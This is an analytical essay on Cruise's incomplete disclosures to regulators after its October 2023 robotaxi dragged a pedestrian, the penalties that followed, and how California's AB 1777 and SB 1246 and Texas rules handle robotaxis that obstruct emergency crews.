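More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed anyone in government on October 3, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC. They included senior leaders and several of the people who gave the briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". They assumed officials would notice the dragging and ask about it.

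Matt Wood, the engineer who played the video, reportedly had trouble with his home computer's internet connection. The times below come from Luu's notes on the report.

| October 3 | Audience | What Cruise showed | What it volunteered about the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Press | A statement blaming the Nissan, and a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Nothing; employees say they did not yet know |
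| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transportation adviser | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The full video, which froze or went black at key moments | Nothing |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | The full video, by Cruise's account, with connection problems | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | No video | Nothing |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | Nothing, but officials saw it and asked |

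The plan worked only in the last meeting, where officials could see the video clearly. No agency in that meeting could suspend Cruise's permits or order a recall.

The DMV says that the video it saw did not include the pull-over, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had played. On October 10, the DMV asked for a more complete video. Cruise offered to show it by screen share, then uploaded the file three days later, after the DMV clarified which version it wanted.

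On the call with the California Public Utilities Commission, a Cruise employee said that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the full video. In *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023), a commission analyst swore that she had received no such offer. But a different analyst took the call, so the declaration doesn't settle what Cruise offered that day.

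Cruise's crash report to NHTSA left out everything after the robotaxi's first stop, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Federal rules require the report within a day, and the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed it less than an hour after uploading the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. on October 3, so connection problems can't explain the omissions in its written reports.

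The ten-day report, filed on October 11, also omitted the dragging. The paralegal who submitted it had checked for updates, but nobody had said to add the dragging. According to NHTSA, the first written report to describe it came on November 3. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith points out that even then Cruise included the dragging only "at the urging of GM".

Cruise never corrected its statement to the press. At 6:45 a.m. on October 3, chief executive Kyle Vogt and communications vice president Aaron McLear discussed changing it or releasing the full video, and decided against both. When Forbes asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise declined to comment and stood by the statement. On October 24, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The CPUC had received that video only five days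 earlier, in response to a formal request.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It also found that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting early news reports that their car had caused the first collision.

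Some evidence supports this. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging, and it replayed the same video for the city's police and firefighters. The most suspicious request for a shortened video, to "cut it there" once the pedestrian landed in front of the car, came at 1:12 a.m., before Wood's first message about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise probably never showed regulators that version.

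It is hard to defend Cruise's staff for relying on the video after it froze, when they could have described the missing seconds in one sentence. They had discussed the dragging while preparing for the NHTSA meeting, so they knew it mattered. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so it based its conclusion mainly on the recollections and messages of the people under suspicion.

In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge. The offense was giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation.

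Cruise had good reasons to settle regardless of what its employees had intended, and an intent to "influence" falls short of a cover-up. The charge also concerned the written report, so the admission doesn't show that anyone deliberately spoiled the video briefings. Still, Cruise's admission of intent in a criminal case is stronger evidence than the more favorable opinion of a law firm it had hired.

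The case that Cruise misled the public is clearer. Smith argues that Cruise came to do this intentionally at some point. The head of communications said Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but Smith points out that Cruise had already shared something. When Vogt and McLear decided to leave the statement unchanged, they knew it omitted the dragging.

Intent mattered less to the CPUC. Its rules forbid misleading the commission, and according to the ruling, a company can break them by omitting essential facts, even unintentionally. This is a sensible standard for safety reports because a regulator can't act on a dangerous maneuver it doesn't know about, whether the company hid it or forgot to mention it.

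### What punished the maneuver and what punished the silence

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023. In *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said there was "no set time for a suspension". Under the CPUC's rules, the decision also suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers without a driver, which immediately stopped its driverless service in California.

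The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two separate grounds, that its vehicles might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the driverless testing permit, the department wrote that Cruise's omission of information itself "puts the safety of the public at risk" because it hindered the department's evaluation.

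| Consequence | Punished or corrected the maneuver | Punished the silence |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Software recall, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, June 2024 | No | Yes |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | No | Yes |
| Federal criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | No | Yes |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to report. None of these agencies fined the company for dragging the pedestrian. The only known payment connected with her injuries is the private settlement, which was several times larger.

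The CPUC's penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full account, or $112,500 in total. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and in January 2024 a commission judge asked it to justify not paying the $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that $112,500 was the maximum allowable. It was the maximum under the section on passenger carriers, but the commission's ruling had also cited a section on public utilities that allows up to $100,000 per offense. If that section had applied to Cruise, 15 daily offenses could have cost it $1.5 million.

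Although the commission punished Cruise for giving an incomplete account, SFist (2024) reported that it rejected calls for an independent investigation.

Besides a fine, NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to correct four other crash reports and write a plan for better reporting. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks. These conditions could have revealed more about the company's fallbacks than a fine, but Cruise closed before the two years were up.

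Nobody can know whether Cruise would have kept its permits by being candid, though Quinn Emanuel's description of the DMV's suspension as a "self-inflicted wound" suggests that it might have. The DMV's first ground for the suspension was the cars' behavior, which a full explanation on October 3 would not have made safer. Candor might even have led to an earlier suspension.

An earlier suspension would have been better for public safety. Cruise's leaders had decided not to ground the fleet, so its driverless cars kept operating for three weeks with software that could let them drive on after the same kind of mistake. This was the main practical harm of Cruise's failure to disclose, and it was just as serious even if that failure was unintentional.

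Cruise grounded its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. It later resumed some driving with humans behind the wheel. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The fines were too small to explain that decision. The suspension did more damage because it stopped the service while rivals kept growing, but no regulator ordered Cruise to close.

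### Police notices and emergency zones under AB 1777

None of these penalties dealt with ordinary stalls. California passed its first law on such stalls, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The section takes effect only once the DMV issues regulations for these notices.

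Under the section, a notice carries no fine and does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, so it is much weaker than a ticket. Earlier drafts would have had police cite the manufacturer, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). One draft would also have let the DMV restrict a company's hours, roads or area when a full suspension was unnecessary.

Assemblymember Phil Ting argued that with enough notices, the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits, Land Line reported. Critics replied that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass it on to the DMV. The failure to pass on notices is the more worrying problem after Cruise, because the DMV again depends on companies being willing to report on themselves. Police could solve this with little effort by sending the DMV a copy directly.

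The law's duties toward emergency crews began on July 1, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces their current wording:

- A remote worker must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials near a car must be able to reach a remote worker through it within 30 seconds.
- If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it in an emergency.
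- Within two minutes of an "emergency geofencing message", the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area named in it.

The DMV cannot renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the first three duties. The section sets no specific penalty for ignoring a geofencing message, but the DMV can still suspend permits under its general powers.

The duty to give access would have applied on April 29, 2023, when Waymo's remote staff refused to let a fire crew take manual control. The phone rule would apply to a repeat of the 53-minute hold during the December 2025 blackout. A geofencing message might have kept two Cruise cars away from the fallen wires on Clay Street in March 2023, if officials had sent one as they closed the block. The two-minute limit applies only to issuing the instruction, so cars may take longer to leave the area. The software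 also needs a safe way to follow the instruction, since a car that responds by stopping inside the area could make the obstruction worse.

### Thirty minutes under SB 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The law lets cities and counties sue for civil penalties when robotaxi companies fail to deal with obstructions. The company pays any penalties to the city or county that brings the case.

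A "local incident technician" is someone who comes to the car and can drive it away or have it towed. The company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a car is obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. It can be fined up to $5,000 for each violation. It also faces a separate penalty of up to $10,000 per car when a car interferes with an emergency or police operation for more than 30 minutes.

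Under the law, the 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician. A crew that first spends ten minutes trying to get a remote worker to move the car could wait 40 minutes before the company faces the larger penalty. Moon's *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (2026) leaves out this condition and summarizes the rule as a penalty for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes. Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) describes the bill similarly.

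Few of the cases from 2023 would qualify:

| Obstruction in San Francisco | Reported time | Larger penalty under SB 1246 |
|---|---|---|
| Post Street, July 14 | 30 seconds | No |
| Engine 2's station, June 5 and 7 | More than 2 and 8 minutes | No |
| Station 5, July 28 | 17 minutes | No |
| Legion of Honor, August 5 | 25 minutes for Waymo's response | No |
| Silver Avenue, August 21 | About 45 minutes | Only if the crew asked for a technician early and the emergency lasted long enough |

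Even one of the sponsor's main examples is a borderline case. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes a driverless car that became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

The law may do more about fleet failures. When a shared fault immobilizes a substantial number of cars, the company must immediately tell local emergency dispatchers the cars' locations and condition. It must also send technicians to cars that remote staff cannot recover. The June 2022 Cruise server fault would clearly count. It is less clear whether the December 2025 blackout would, because the power cut came from outside the company, but a city could argue that the backlog in Waymo's remote assistance was the shared fault.

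The North Beach incident is even harder to fit under the law, which covers failures arising from shared systems. A pedestrian stopped the first car, and others queued behind it on a narrow street. Cruise would still have had to send a technician immediately once it knew the cars were obstructing traffic.

Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in their plans, and enough staff to answer every request immediately. The staffing requirement matters for the blackout because the law excuses phone network failures beyond a company's control, but not a shortage of remote workers.

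### What the cities and the bill's critics wanted

Cal Cities argued that California law did not require companies to provide help at the scene, so local crews had to clear the road at taxpayers' expense. San Francisco's records support this, since police and firefighters moved several cars themselves. Under SB 1246, cities can collect penalties if they sue successfully, but companies don't have to pay for the time crews spend on a car cleared within the limit.

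The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, opposed an early draft of SB 1246 in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It argued that the bill conflicted with AB 1777 and with rules the DMV had spent two years preparing, and that it replaced performance standards with arbitrary prescriptions. For example, a company whose software needed less help might meet the same safety goal with fewer remote workers.

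This argument was strongest against the staffing ratio. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, lawmakers changed the proposed minimum from one remote worker per three cars to one per five. Even the looser ratio would have required a fleet of 3,000 cars, like Waymo's in early 2026, to have 600 people on duty instead of about 70, however good its software was. The enacted law has no ratio and instead requires enough staff to answer all requests.

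The argument is weaker against limits on response time, because a fire crew cares how long the obstruction lasts, whatever technology the company uses. But lawmakers relaxed those limits too. An early version of the bill gave a technician 10 minutes to arrive. A later one allowed 20 minutes and required companies to meet that limit 90% of the time. The final law leaves the times to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by July 2028.

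The guidelines may have little force. The $5,000 penalty is for failing to dispatch a technician, and the section that authorizes it does not mention the guidelines. A company that immediately sends someone from an hour away, about as far as Cruise's help was on July 27, 2023, could argue that it has complied. If the crew gets past the car in the meantime, the larger penalty might not apply either.

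### The DMV's new regulations and the Texas rules

The DMV's 2026 regulations set standards for remote workers and require companies to update their plans for working with first responders every year, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. They also repeat the 30-second and two-minute limits from AB 1777.

The most useful new requirement may be that operators must report immobilized vehicles, system failures and hard braking. These reports could reveal a stall that caused no crash, even if nobody called 911. SB 1246 will add quarterly reports on obstructions and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries for each manufacturer. Both sets of reports need clear definitions to avoid incompatible totals like those of 2023.

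Cortese welcomed the regulations only as further proof that his bill, SB 1246, was necessary. In *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, he said that "innovation without accountability cannot be tolerated when public safety is at stake". The regulations and the bill differ mainly in enforcement. The DMV can act against a company's permit, while SB 1246 gives cities a way to act without first persuading a state agency, which they lacked in 2023.

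Under Texas Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law whose rules took effect in 2026, a company needs authorization from the state Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers commercially without a human driver. It must state that its cars can reach a minimal-risk condition if the driving system fails, and give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

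A crash like the Cruise dragging would give Texas grounds to act. An ordinary stall is a harder case because a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal-risk condition under the usual definition. The state's main sanction is to withdraw permission to operate, which it is unlikely to do over a single car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes. California's smaller penalties are easier to use for such cases, although the 30-minute limit would still exclude a two-minute blockage.

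### What the penalties encourage

Penalizing a company when its cars stand still could lead it to repeat Cruise's mistake of making a car move before anyone has checked for a person underneath. SB 1246 mostly avoids this. Its larger penalty depends on how long an obstruction lasts after an official asks for help, so the company gains nothing by having the car move in the first few seconds. The smaller penalty is for failing to send a person, not for failing to move the car.

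An earlier version carried more risk. According to the California Legislature, it would have required companies to clear certain obstructions within five minutes of detecting them if the car could still drive. A remote worker can check the cameras in that time on a normal day, but may not be able to during a blackout or a lost connection, when a company would have a reason to let the software decide alone. The earlier version allowed 30 minutes if the car needed field staff, but a company would still have been better off if it could classify the car as ready to drive.

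The enacted law has no explicit exception for a car that stays put because it may have hit someone. Courts must consider mitigating circumstances, which should protect a company in an obvious case such as that of October 2, 2023, when rescuers told Cruise to keep the car still. A written exception would be safer, because engineers choose a fallback long before any court considers the circumstances.

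Thirty minutes is far too long to wait for a technician during a fire. City officials said a fire doubles in size every minute, which would make it 32 times as large after five minutes. A shorter deadline would not solve this, since no company can have a technician at every fire within a minute or two. Fire crews need a remote worker who answers immediately and manual controls they can use without asking permission. AB 1777 addresses both, so it may protect people in a burning building better than the newer law, which has larger penalties.

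The penalties are also too small to give companies, on their own, much reason to hire more field staff. If keeping one more technician on duty around the clock costs a company $500,000 a year, that technician would have to prevent 50 maximum penalties a year, at $10,000 per car, to cover the expense. San Francisco's fire department filed only 55 reports about all companies in the first seven months of 2023, and few of the obstructions lasted close to 30 minutes.

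Perversely, a company also avoids the larger penalty when firefighters move its car themselves before the 30 minutes run out. A fixed charge for every car that a public employee has to move would correct this. It would be small enough not to push companies into unsafe maneuvers, and it would apply to the two-minute and eight-minute delays that SB 1246 largely misses.
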